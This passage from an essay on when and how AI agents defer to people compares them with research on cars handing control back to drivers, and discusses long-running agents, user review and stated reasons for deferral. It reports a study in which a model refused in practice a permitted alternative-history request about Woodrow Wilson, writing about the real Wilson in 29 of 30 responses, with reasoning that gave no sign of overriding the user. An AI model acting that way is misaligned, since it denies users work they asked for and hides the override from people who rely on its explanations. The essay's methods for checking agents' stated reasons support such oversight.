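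The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by changing the prompt and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as its explanation implies. In one case, a user asked for an alternative history in which US president Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and its reasoning gave no sign that it was overriding the request.

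These studies mostly concern reasons for answers, so applying them to reasons for deferral is an inference. Developers could use the same method to check an agent's stated reason for deferring. If an agent says it stopped because there was no backup, they can add a backup and run the task again. If it still stops, the missing backup wasn't necessary for the stop, although it could have been one of several causes that were each sufficient. A safer design would have ordinary software record which rule or threshold triggered the deferral and use the language model only to put that record into words. This works when an agent stops because it lacks permission to open a file, but not when the language model itself decides to stop.

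### Hours instead of seconds

The largest difference between a car and most other AI systems is that a car can't wait for a person to answer. When an agent stops to ask, usually nothing changes while it waits, and Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. Findings about word order, spoken messages and seven-second time budgets therefore matter little to a programmer who can take ten minutes to answer. They matter more in the few settings where events continue without a decision, such as an operating theatre or a live cyberattack.

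Users who have time to respond face a different problem, because they may have much more to review. Anthropic's August announcement describes leaving agents to run for hours on large tasks. A driver who looks up can see most of the relevant scene through the windscreen, while a user who returns to an agent after three hours may find hundreds of changed files. That user may need more than a reason for the last step, but a full account may be too long to check. Research on takeovers offers no guidance here, because a driver rarely needs to know what the car did an hour ago.

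The choices people make for an AI agent are also more open than a driver's. Drivers mostly decide how to brake and steer, and experimenters can judge the result by the distance to the obstacle. When an agent asks a user which of three designs to use, there may be no correct answer to compare the choice with. Some users don't want to choose at all. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real programming sessions, found people who made vague requests and left the decisions to the agent, although people who corrected its work in detail were more common.

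Finally, drivers have passed a test in the task that the car hands back, and the driving research assumes that they can do it once they understand the situation. A person who asks a chatbot about tax law or a rash may have no such training, and may do worse by overruling the chatbot, as some participants did when they overruled the language models. The chatbot may then do better to defer to someone else, such as an accountant or a doctor, and the most useful reason for deferring is one that the user can pass on to that person.
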